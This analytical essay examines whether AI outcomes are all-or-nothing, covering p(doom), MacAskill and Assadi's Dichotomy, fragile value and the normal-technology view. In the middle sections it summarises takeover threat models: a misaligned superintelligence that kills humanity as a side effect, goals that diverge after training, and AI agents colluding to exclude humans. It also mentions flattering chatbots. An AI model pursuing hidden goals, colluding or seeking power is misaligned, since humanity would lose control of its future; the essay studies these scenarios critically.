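# How belief in all-or-nothing AI outcomes shapes risk appetite and strategy

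## What does it mean to call AI outcomes all-or-nothing?

People who hold the all-or-nothing view expect advanced artificial intelligence to lead either to a future far better than anything humans have known or to ruin, and they give little weight to anything in between. Others expect a lasting mixed world that AI improves in some respects and worsens in others. Which view is right affects how much risk of catastrophe it makes sense to accept, whether to race a rival, when to launch a powerful system and what to work on.

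The best-known picture of all-or-nothing AI outcomes is a chart by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who do not hold that view themselves. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (June 2025) plots US output per person from 1870 to 2024 and four paths it might take by 2050. The first path continues the historical trend of about 1.9 percent growth a year. The second is slightly higher because AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. The other two depict a "technological singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything, scarcity ends and output per person shoots upward. In the other version, the machines turn malevolent, humanity dies out and output drops to zero.

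The chart spread widely, usually as a picture of three futures, because the two moderate lines nearly coincide. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* puts the gap between them at roughly $2,900 per American per year by 2050. Sean Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, correctly complained that neither extreme line rests on a model or a regression. Wynne and Derr call both extreme lines hypothetical, attach no probabilities to any of the four, and see little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either extreme. The chart is therefore not evidence for the all-or-nothing view, but it makes the view easy to state as the belief that AI will follow one of the two extreme lines rather than either moderate one.

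Some of the space on the chart is empty because Wynne and Derr drew only the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range, 0.3 points. The range runs up to 3.0, with a median of 1.5. Growth above that range would still fall short of a vertical line. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas calculated that becoming ten times richer in 15 years requires growth of 16.6 percent a year. They dismiss predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade, but a world growing that fast is at least conceivable, and it would be neither the end of scarcity nor the end of humanity.

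Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is behind both extreme lines. Definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, contrasts it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which only matches human performance. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe a system more capable than large organisations of people. Whether such a system would push the line up or down depends largely on alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these intentions may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system could serve one of these faithfully at the expense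 of the others.

### Survival, value and power

People who call AI outcomes all-or-nothing may be making any of three claims. The survival claim is that AI will either kill humanity or leave it alive, and that everything depends on which happens. The value claim is that the future will be either close to the best attainable or close to worthless. The power claim is that one actor, perhaps a company, a state or an AI system, will win everything and leave its rivals with nothing. Each claim can be true without the others, but they often appear together. All three would be true if a misaligned superintelligence took over the world, killed everyone and filled the universe with things of no value.

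Survival can be all-or-nothing even when the value of the future is not. Suppose AI might kill everyone, but if it doesn't, humanity's resources remain split among many states and creeds, some of which use their share well and some badly. Humanity then either survives or dies out, but if it survives, its future could have almost any value, and no single group controls it. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar distinction between survival and value. In *Introducing Better Futures*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 percent, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future.

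The value claim can be true even if nobody dies. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026) describe a misaligned superintelligence that takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas. Someone who feared only extinction could feel relieved, but the future would still be close to worthless. The value claim also doesn't require anyone to take control. MacAskill and Assadi mention evolutionary processes that irrevocably erode everything worth having. If extinction were ruled out, power stayed dispersed, and competition either wore away everything of value or gave way to a society that got nearly everything right, only the value claim would be true.

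A contest for power can be all-or-nothing even when survival and the value of the future are not. Suppose a permanent dictator rules the whole world and humanity survives. One person has won all the power, but as MacAskill and Assadi point out, the result could lie anywhere from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wants.

The power claim draws on the term "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014 for a technological lead big enough to bring complete world domination. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces much of Silicon Valley's thinking about China to this idea. A superintelligence might provide such an advantage by crippling an adversary's military command systems, or by improving itself until its owner's scientific lead becomes insurmountable. Another Lowy Institute essay, *Nuclear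 fallacy*, explains how this affects the appetite for risk. No firm would ordinarily build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding, but the calculation changes when the prize is, in theory, the world. In this argument, "nothing" describes the outcome for the loser. A government that comes second might lose everything it cares about, even in a world that most other people would find tolerable. That prospect may be enough to make it race, even if it has no view about the value of the future.

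### Why one number cannot settle the matter

These distinctions get lost in the figure that people quote most often, p(doom). A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In practice, people use the figure for different outcomes. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gives a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that people survive. These figures are also not measurements. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, described all such numbers as wild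 guesses, as Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

The probability of "doom" can vary enormously depending on what the word means. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong forum post, imagines a conversation in which Bob says his figure is about 5 percent and that building AI is worth the risk. Bob privately thinks humanity is 95 percent likely to lose control of its future and accepts this as part of building AI, but Alice assumes the 5 percent covers loss of control too. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, another LessWrong post, makes the general point that a 20 percent chance of doom, as many people use the word, is compatible with a 90 to 98 percent chance of existential catastrophe as Bostrom defines it.

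The example behind those figures is a future in which AI systems leave humanity the Solar System and keep the rest of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach. This might be splendid compared with life today, but it is barely above zero compared with what humanity could have done with the galaxies. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this future and still put it at opposite ends of their scales. Some of the disagreement over whether middle outcomes exist is about where the top of the scale is, which technology forecasts cannot settle.

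### Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi state the value claim most exactly, under the name Dichotomy, and then argue against it. Dichotomy concerns the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. It is the claim that the probability distribution of this difference is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take", meaning that it has two separate peaks. A significant share of the probability is at or near zero, another significant share is at some high positive value, and there is little in between.

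Dichotomy, as MacAskill and Assadi define it, includes the claim that nothing anyone does can move outcomes outside the two clusters. A forecast that the future, left alone, has an even chance of being superb or worthless therefore falls short of Dichotomy. Governments might still be able to sign a treaty that divided the resources of space among groups with different values, some of which would use them superbly and others poorly, so that the whole came out at 60 percent of the best attainable. If they could, the forecast would leave out intermediate outcomes only because nobody had yet chosen to pursue them. Dichotomy implies that no treaty or other action could have this effect, which is a much stronger claim, and one can easily believe the two-peaked forecast while rejecting it.

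The definition also excludes some people who might seem to fit it. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put p(doom) at 99.99 percent. That distribution has one peak, because it leaves almost no probability for the good cluster. Dichotomy describes people who think both extremes are realistic possibilities, and for them the obvious strategy is to shift probability from the bad cluster to the good one. This is roughly Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, which recommends maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

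### A coin toss and a sure thing

A toy case shows why the shape of the distribution matters as well as its average. Let 0 stand for a worthless future and 100 for the best attainable. One option is a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 100. The other is a sure 50. The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so the gamble is worth

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50,

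and the sure thing is worth 50 as well. Someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either.

Most people would take a sure 50 points over an even chance of 100 or 0. Preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average payoff is called risk aversion, and a common way to model it is to give each additional point less weight than the one before. For example, if a cautious person weighs outcomes by their square roots, the sure 50 scores about 7.1, while the gamble scores half of 10, which is 5, the same as a sure 25. This weighting is easy to justify when the points represent money, because extra money adds less to a person's life the more they already have. It is harder to justify when the points already represent everything that matters about a future, and philosophers disagree over whether this kind of caution is reasonable at all.

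The fallback is what a person gets by declining the gamble, and its value strongly affects their choice. If the fallback is 50, which is the gamble's average, the cautious person declines and the risk-neutral person is indifferent. If it is 30, the risk-neutral person gambles, but the cautious person still declines because their switching point is 25. At 20, both gamble. The break-even risk is the probability of getting 0 that makes the gamble and declining equally attractive for a given fallback.

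Two people can expect the same value from AI on average and still disagree about which policies would help. Suppose one thinks AI will bring an outcome worth either 0 or 100, at even odds, while the other is certain it will bring 50. Both expect 50 on average. A safety measure that shifts one percentage point of probability from ruin to success adds one point of expected value under the first person's beliefs, but nothing under the second's, because the second person sees no chance of ruin. A reform that makes middling outcomes a tenth better adds five points under the second person's beliefs, but nothing under the first's, because the first person sees no chance of a middling outcome.

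Suppose two people are offered a launch with a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 40 percent chance of one worth 0. Without the launch, the first expects even odds of 100 or 0, and the second expects 50 for certain. The launch raises the average from 50 to 60 for both. The first should accept however cautious she is, because when only two outcomes are possible, anyone with a reasonable attitude to risk prefers better odds of the good one. The second may prefer the certain 50. If he values outcomes by their square roots, the launch scores 6 and the certain 50 scores 7.1, so he turns the launch down.

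The all-or-nothing view can make a person bolder, without making her more optimistic or fonder of risk, because it removes the option of a sure 50. Someone who accepts Dichotomy can grant that the present world is neither superb nor worthless, and that people could choose to stay in it for a while, but she thinks it will eventually lead to 0 or 100. For her, declining today's gamble means facing a later one, at odds that may be better or worse. Someone who rejects Dichotomy can think that declining might secure a decent world for good. The two could agree on the chance that a launch ends in disaster and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

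## Why might the future be either near-best or nearly worthless?

Writers on AI safety have mostly explained why a future with superintelligence might be worth nothing. They have said much less about why a future that avoids this outcome should be close to the best attainable, so a complete case for the all-or-nothing view also needs premises about value.

### An indifferent superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the best-known case for ruin in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and they call for a treaty to stop anyone from building one. Kraus (2025) lays out their reasoning and then disputes it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

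The reasoning starts from how companies make AI. Engineers run a simple optimisation procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until a language model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will act in a new situation. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also tends to give it goals, at least in the sense that a chess program acts as if it wants to win. Those goals may differ from the ones its developers had in mind. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, yet modern humans crave ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, an AI that was helpful and honest throughout training might pursue something quite different once it had options that training never covered.

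Such an AI could kill people without hating them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable starts a pandemic, improves itself and eventually covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose any conflict with a superintelligence, because it could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use science that no human had discovered.

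The AI might not be completely indifferent to people. Humans no longer need horses but still keep them because some people like them. Similarly, an AI with even a slight regard for people could leave them a tiny share of the universe while giving up almost nothing. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that niceness is not a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not therefore 95 percent nice, and most ways of having slightly human-like preferences would not give humanity a slightly nice future. This is a good reason not to count on the AI's kindness, though it does not show that kindness is improbable. If humanity kept only the Solar System and the AI wasted everything else, the claim that everyone would die would fail, but the claim that the future would be nearly worthless would be almost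 unaffected.

### Takeoff and the first critical try

A fast takeoff is a rapid jump from AI that is worse than humans at most intellectual tasks to AI that is far better. It could happen if AI became good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improved version were better at making the next one. Whoever started this process first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, so fast takeoff is the main support for the power claim.

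Developers also seem to have only one chance to get alignment right. They normally learn from failures, but this one would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, whose defects may appear only when it is too far away to repair. They also compare it to running a nuclear reactor, where a reaction can escalate faster than operators can respond, and to computer security, where an intelligent adversary looks for the one case the defenders missed, as a superintelligence could do with its own safeguards.

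Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*, objects that this argument depends on a fast takeoff, which the book covers in only two sentences. If progress is continuous, developers can study systems that closely resemble the next ones, and they get more than one try. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from village idiot to Einstein almost instantly, but Collier points out that it has spent a long time between those levels.

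Yudkowsky denies that the argument depends on fast takeoff. Rob Bensinger, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the book on this point with an analogy. A ruler tries to prevent a coup by giving his general only one new soldier a day. The army still eventually grows big enough to seize power, and every earlier test of the general's loyalty took place when a coup would have failed. The book's supplement, as quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the two periods Before and After. Developers have to align an AI Before, while it is too weak to take over, and the alignment has to hold After, once it is strong enough. Bensinger also notes that the book's story about the AI Sable describes a slow takeoff, in which AI stalls at around human level.

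The analogy shows that slow progress still leaves an untested step, but not how large that step is. A ruler who has watched a general for years under many kinds of temptation has some evidence, though not proof, of what the general would do with a larger army. As Kraus observes, Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a sharp divide between AI that is safe to study and AI that is powerful enough to kill everyone.

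The analogy also gives the ruler only one general, whereas a slow takeoff could produce billions of capable AI agents. A system that wanted to take over would have to defeat or recruit many of them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agents would collude and exclude humans, because nobody would know how to keep any of them on humanity's side. If so, humanity would lose to many AI agents together, and no single system would need to win. Slow progress therefore weakens the power claim more than it weakens the survival claim.

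Nobody knows how fast takeoff will be. Paul Christiano, who perhaps did more than any other researcher to popularise the idea of gradual progress, put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30 percent in 2018. He later said he might raise it to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he did lose, as Bensinger recounts. MacAskill's best guess, in his response to Bensinger, is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years' worth of progress will happen in one. He gives a much larger intelligence explosion a 10 to 20 percent chance. One commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's case for expecting AI to cause extinction, estimates that three years of work with near-human AI before superintelligence would cut the chance of a takeover to about a third of what it would otherwise be.

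The danger of the untested step also depends on whether AI can help with alignment. MacAskill imagines humans aligning a slightly weaker AI, then working with it to align the next one, and so on. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI clever enough to find the solution would be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. Bensinger expects this process to yield almost no progress if companies race. The LessWrong post *How hard a problem is alignment?* is more hopeful about the task, placing its difficulty somewhere between that of the steam engine and the Apollo programme. It describes the work as perhaps 10 to 20 percent complete, but expresses doubt that researchers will finish in time.

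These arguments make a large chance of ruin believable without making ruin nearly certain. Near-certain ruin would be a problem for the all-or-nothing view, which also needs a substantial chance of a near-best future. Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI, which leaves hardly any probability for a good outcome. MacAskill's range for the risk of an AI takeover, 1 to 40 percent, leaves room for clusters of near-best and nearly worthless futures, but also for merely disappointing ones in which developers align AI imperfectly.

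### Fragile value

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that an AI with almost all of humanity's values could still create a nearly worthless future. A mind that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A second mind might care about the feeling of discovery but not about discovering anything, and so live in a permanent illusion. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them.

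In each case a single omission ruins the future. "A single blow and all value shatters", Yudkowsky writes, though he adds that not every possible blow would do this. He does not object to a future full of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he could never understand, but he argues that some mind has to want such a wonderful future for it to happen, and most goals would not lead there.

The argument assumes that the value of the future is more like a product than an average. Suppose a good future needs ten things, each scored between 0 and 1. An AI that scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth achieves 0.9 if the scores are averaged, but 0 if they are multiplied together. An AI that scores 0.5 on all ten achieves 0.5 if the scores are averaged, but only about 0.001 if they are multiplied. A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* has something like multiplication in mind when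 suggesting that a few wrong factors could bring the future close to zero.

It is plausible that consciousness multiplies the value of everything else, since a universe that nobody experiences may well have no value. This is much less plausible for music, because a future without music but with love, discovery and friendship still seems to have a great deal of value, even though something is lost. Yudkowsky's examples show that some near misses would be disastrous, which is all he claims for them. The claim that the future will be either near-best or nearly worthless requires almost all near misses to be disastrous.

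The examples also involve minds that control the whole universe and pursue an incomplete goal to the limit. An AI with several competing goals, or one that faced rivals, might do less damage. The omissions from its goals also wouldn't necessarily be random. Collier notes that today's models learn from human writing and that their failures have had rather human motives, citing chatbots that flatter users to keep them engaged and Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved like a jealous lover.

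Yudkowsky no longer relies much on the fragility of value to predict extinction. In a comment that Bensinger quotes, he explains that the book doesn't depend on the idea because current technology is too poor to produce an AI with nearly the right goals. He expects training to instil goals that look right in familiar situations but lead to very different outcomes in unfamiliar ones. The book's argument that everyone dies can therefore succeed even if value is not fragile. The claim that the future will be either near-best or nearly worthless depends more on fragility, because without it an AI with nearly the right goals could produce a future of middling value.

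If value is fragile, human survival may not be enough for a near-best future, because the argument applies to human minds as well as artificial ones. If leaving out one value can ruin the future, then people whose ideals differ slightly from the right ones could also ruin it by pursuing those ideals with enough power. Fragility therefore helps explain why so many futures might be worthless, but makes it harder to see why those under human control would be near-best.

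### Convergence on the best

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, compares the search for a near-best future to a voyage to an uninhabited island. MacAskill and Moorhouse define a near-best future as one at least 90 percent as good as the best feasible future. A ship might reach the island because its crew navigate well or because the island is too big to miss. Defenders of the all-or-nothing view can likewise argue that humanity might reach a near-best future because people steer towards one or because so many possible futures are near-best.

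In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), Beckstead argued that altruists should consider lasting improvements to values and institutions as well as existential risk. Bostrom replied by email that many such changes already count as avoiding existential catastrophe, and that extinction is "quite dichotomous". He added that many civilisations, if they were good enough to begin with, might eventually "asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1 percent of the attainable value would eventually achieve 90 percent. They compare such a civilisation to an object passing close to a planet, which either escapes or falls in.

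Wealth might drive this convergence. People's selfish wants tend to run out, while there is always more good to do. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is

ln(x) + y/1,000,

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. An extra unit of spending on herself adds 1/x, and an extra unit on doing good adds 1/1,000. She spends everything on herself until x reaches 1,000, and everything beyond that on doing good. If she has 500 units, she gives nothing. If she has a billion, she gives 99.9999 percent. Even a faint preference for the good could therefore direct most of the resources of a very rich civilisation.

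*Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons to doubt this. Some selfish desires may never be satisfied, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. The wish to be the richest person alive can be satisfied, but if many people have it, they can compete without limit. And people who spend almost everything on their ideals may have the wrong ideals, and might, for example, fill the universe with temples to a favoured god.

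A dictator is an even harder case for the argument. A person with permanent control over the world might learn what is good and not care, or could arrange never to learn it if the knowledge would change their mind. If the power claim is right and a single actor wins everything, convergence becomes less likely, because nobody else can correct that actor's values. Dispersed power leaves more room for correction, but MacAskill and Assadi doubt that even cultural evolution would force all societies to become alike, since future people could understand the pressure and coordinate against it.

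Bostrom himself accepted in the same email that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, with corresponding effects on the value of the long-term future. Beckstead replied that only someone highly confident of convergence can be confident that reducing existential risk matters more than improving the future in other ways. That seems right, because it is much harder to be confident that nearly all good societies will end up close to the best than to believe that they tend to improve.

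### A ceiling on value

A wide range of futures might instead be near-best. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy, free and varied lives, with no war and hardly any suffering. Most people would not trade a guarantee of this world for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. That suggests the utopia has a large share of the value a future could have. If there is a ceiling on value and most surviving civilisations come close to it, then futures divide into extinction and near-perfection. A ceiling would also stop tiny chances of enormous value from dominating every decision.

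One version of the idea takes the sum of everyone's wellbeing and passes it through a function that always rises but never exceeds a limit:

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ).

Here v₁ to vₙ are the wellbeing levels of the n people. The function f could be the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises almost linearly at first and then levels off just below 1. Suppose the input to f is 0.1 for total wellbeing so far, and will be between 3 and 300 for surviving futures. The world so far is then worth about 0.1 and every surviving future at least 0.995, so the outcomes form two clusters, as Dichotomy requires.

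The clusters disappear if the ceiling is in the wrong place. If it is much higher, so that surviving futures score between 0.03 and 3 before the function is applied, their values are spread between about 0.03 and 0.995. If it is much lower, so that the world so far scores 3, then 99.5 percent of all possible value exists today and there is little left to gain from survival. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that the ceiling would have to fall within a relatively small range. The size of that range depends on how large surviving civilisations become. If nearly all of them settle many star systems, it could span many powers of ten, which makes this objection weaker than it first appears.

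Other objections do not depend on the size of that range. If total value has a ceiling, the worth of an action today depends on how much happiness there was in ancient Egypt, or is now in distant alien civilisations, and it seems absurd that either should matter. If there are many aliens, humanity can only move the total along a short stretch of the curve, which is almost straight. The ceiling would then not separate humanity's possible futures into near-best and nearly worthless ones.

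The most serious difficulty concerns bad futures, because the value of happiness may have a limit but it is hard to believe that the badness of suffering does. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an "infernotopia", in which the whole solar system's resources support beings who live long lives of excruciating pain. Suppose someone could use a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly before this began or make the infernotopia ten times bigger. If ten times as many victims makes it ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of the painless ending is above 90 percent. (The paper gives the condition as a chance below 10 percent, which looks like a slip.) Many people would accept roughly those odds, but few would think a utopia ten times larger was ten times better.

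If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, futures can vary continuously from worthless to terrible, and Dichotomy fails. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If a utopia around one star is already nearly as good as a future can be, then the worst future, in which every star system is a hell, is over 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Human survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of that outcome were more than about one in 10²², so someone who relied on this argument to defend Maxipok could end up with a reason to favour extinction.

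### Why almost-best might be almost worthless

MacAskill and Assadi's third argument, "extremity of the best", leads to the same two clusters from nearly the opposite premise. Suppose some ideal use of matter and energy produces vastly more value than any other. If happiness is all that matters, it might be whatever physical process generates the most intense pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that fills the universe with this process achieves close to the maximum value, while one that does anything else achieves almost nothing by comparison. The common-sense utopia would then be near the bottom of the scale, whereas a low ceiling would place it near the top.

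*Beyond Existential Risk* makes the claim precise by comparing the average value per unit of resources for two groups of ways a surviving civilisation might use its resources. The first group contains only uses at least 90 percent as efficient as the very best. The second contains uses that have positive value but are less than 90 percent as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. Extremity of the best is true if the second average is less than a thousandth of the first.

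People choose how to use resources, often with some idea of what is worthwhile, so we should judge the future's prospects by the outcomes they are likely to choose. Almost every possible arrangement of matter has no value, but it doesn't follow that almost any future will have none. Almost every possible arrangement also fails to be a working car, yet manufacturers make working cars because they set out to do so.

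Evidence is mixed on whether the best experiences are far better than good ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky described seizures with a few seconds of bliss worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings seem to behave similarly. Both findings could be right. For example, holding twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, while either is many times better than eating ice cream.

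People's choices, however, suggest a limit on how much better the best possible experience is than the best that humans have now. One such choice is between ten years in which every moment is as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of feeling nothing good or bad overall. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who chooses the ten years seems to think that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best human one. But people may be unable to imagine such an experience. Humans faced no evolutionary pressure to feel joy as intensely as pain, because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a minute but can rarely gain as much in that time. Other kinds of minds might be capable of much better experiences.

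The question is even harder if pleasure is not all that matters. If appreciating beauty is valuable in itself, it's unclear how anyone could show that the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about extremity of the best, which makes it the most promising of their three arguments for the value claim. Even if it is true, different groups might control different parts of space, and the total value would then depend on how much space went to the best use.

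## Why might middling worlds be likely and lasting?

Several different worlds could lie between utopia and extinction. In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), an early attempt to sort the possibilities, Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak describe three. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI ends up like nuclear power, useful but disappointing. In Futurama, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, people go on using it as a tool, and the effects are mostly good. AI-Dystopia makes the same technical assumptions as Futurama, but surveillance spreads, jobs disappear, a tiny elite gets rich, and oppressors no longer depend on humans who might refuse an order. Their other two worlds are the extremes of Singularia, where self-improving AI systems act like benevolent gods toward people, and Paperclipalypse, where such systems wipe people out.

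Aaronson and Barak give no probabilities for these worlds, and they allow that the worlds could mix or change from one to another. They also note that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia, much as people disagree about the present.

AI remains a tool in all three of the middle worlds. The only outcomes listed for AI that becomes something like a new species are paradise and extinction. A commenter on the post, Malcolm S, suggested another world, in which AI changes civilisation dramatically and quickly, but with such a complicated mix of good and bad that people could disagree about whether it was an improvement. A middling world could therefore come about because people and institutions set a slow pace of change, or because AI transforms everything and still leaves a mixed result.

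### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades.

Their reason is that a new technology has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Each stage can move only so fast. Programmers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but medical systems that match human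 diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of failing to modernise it are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these delays should also rule out the extremes. In their view, AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, and many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent or impossible. If they are right, no company or state suddenly takes control of the world, and developers get many chances to correct their mistakes.

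People who expect rapid change reply that a sufficiently capable AI would remove the obstacles to its own adoption. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this position, such a system could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems, so the history of electricity would be a poor guide. Proponents also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying a chatbot is not the same as reorganising work around it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that "think" at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. OpenAI then made GPT-5 choose the right model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. This example supports both sides, because people's habits limited the use of a powerful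 capability for most of a year, and then a single change to the product overcame them.

Two features of the essay limit what we can infer from it about all-or-nothing outcomes. First, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities, and a median gives little information about the extremes. Someone who gave ruin a 25 percent chance, a superb future 25 percent and normal technology 50 percent would also have normal technology as their median. Second, they don't look beyond the world they describe, because they argue that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. A believer in Dichotomy could therefore accept everything they say about the next few decades and still expect history to end near 0 or 100. Slow change would make the fallback more comfortable in the meantime and give people more time to improve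 their odds.

### Fast progress and slow institutions

AI's abilities grew very quickly in the year and a half after the essay appeared. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof and a report on AI speeding up AI research spooked many people in the industry, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026).

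Earlier the same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accepted in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that capabilities would keep improving quickly. They chart views about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many AI executives take only its power seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and insist that AI fit around them. Kapoor and his co-authors want more work in the neglected quadrant, which takes both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously. For example, if AI designs drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they would ask how to make testing faster.

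Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) traces the idea that AI will make humans either godlike or extinct to Vernor Vinge's essays and science fiction of the 1990s. They call it a scandal that this dream still shapes debate, but an idea that began in science fiction can still be true.

A mathematical breakthrough does not refute the normal technology view, because the view is about AI's effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their position, just as a disappointing product should not make anyone more sympathetic to it. Most news about capabilities therefore does not count against the view. Narayanan and Kapoor do concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, automating the research that makes AI better. They also expect that if they are wrong,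 they will probably be entirely wrong.

In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to this. The evidence from 2026 is mixed:

- OpenAI reported that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and 79 percent of checks on training runs. They fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models, as Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, recounts.
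- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked frontier models to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The models' best efforts achieved 15 percent of the improvement.
- *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering, but made so little progress on the questions that the papers' original authors rejected both results.
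- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design studies better than a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to choose better questions. They also cite analyses which contend that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

Kapoor and his co-authors see a growing gap in AI performance between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this pattern, because mathematicians can check a proof. But the rejected papers are weak support, because there were only two, the graders already had their own answers to the questions, and Kapoor and his co-authors help run the project behind the test. Owen and Bye compared the models with only one human innovation. These results suggest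 that AI had not taken over AI research by the autumn of 2026, but they don't show that it will take decades to do so.

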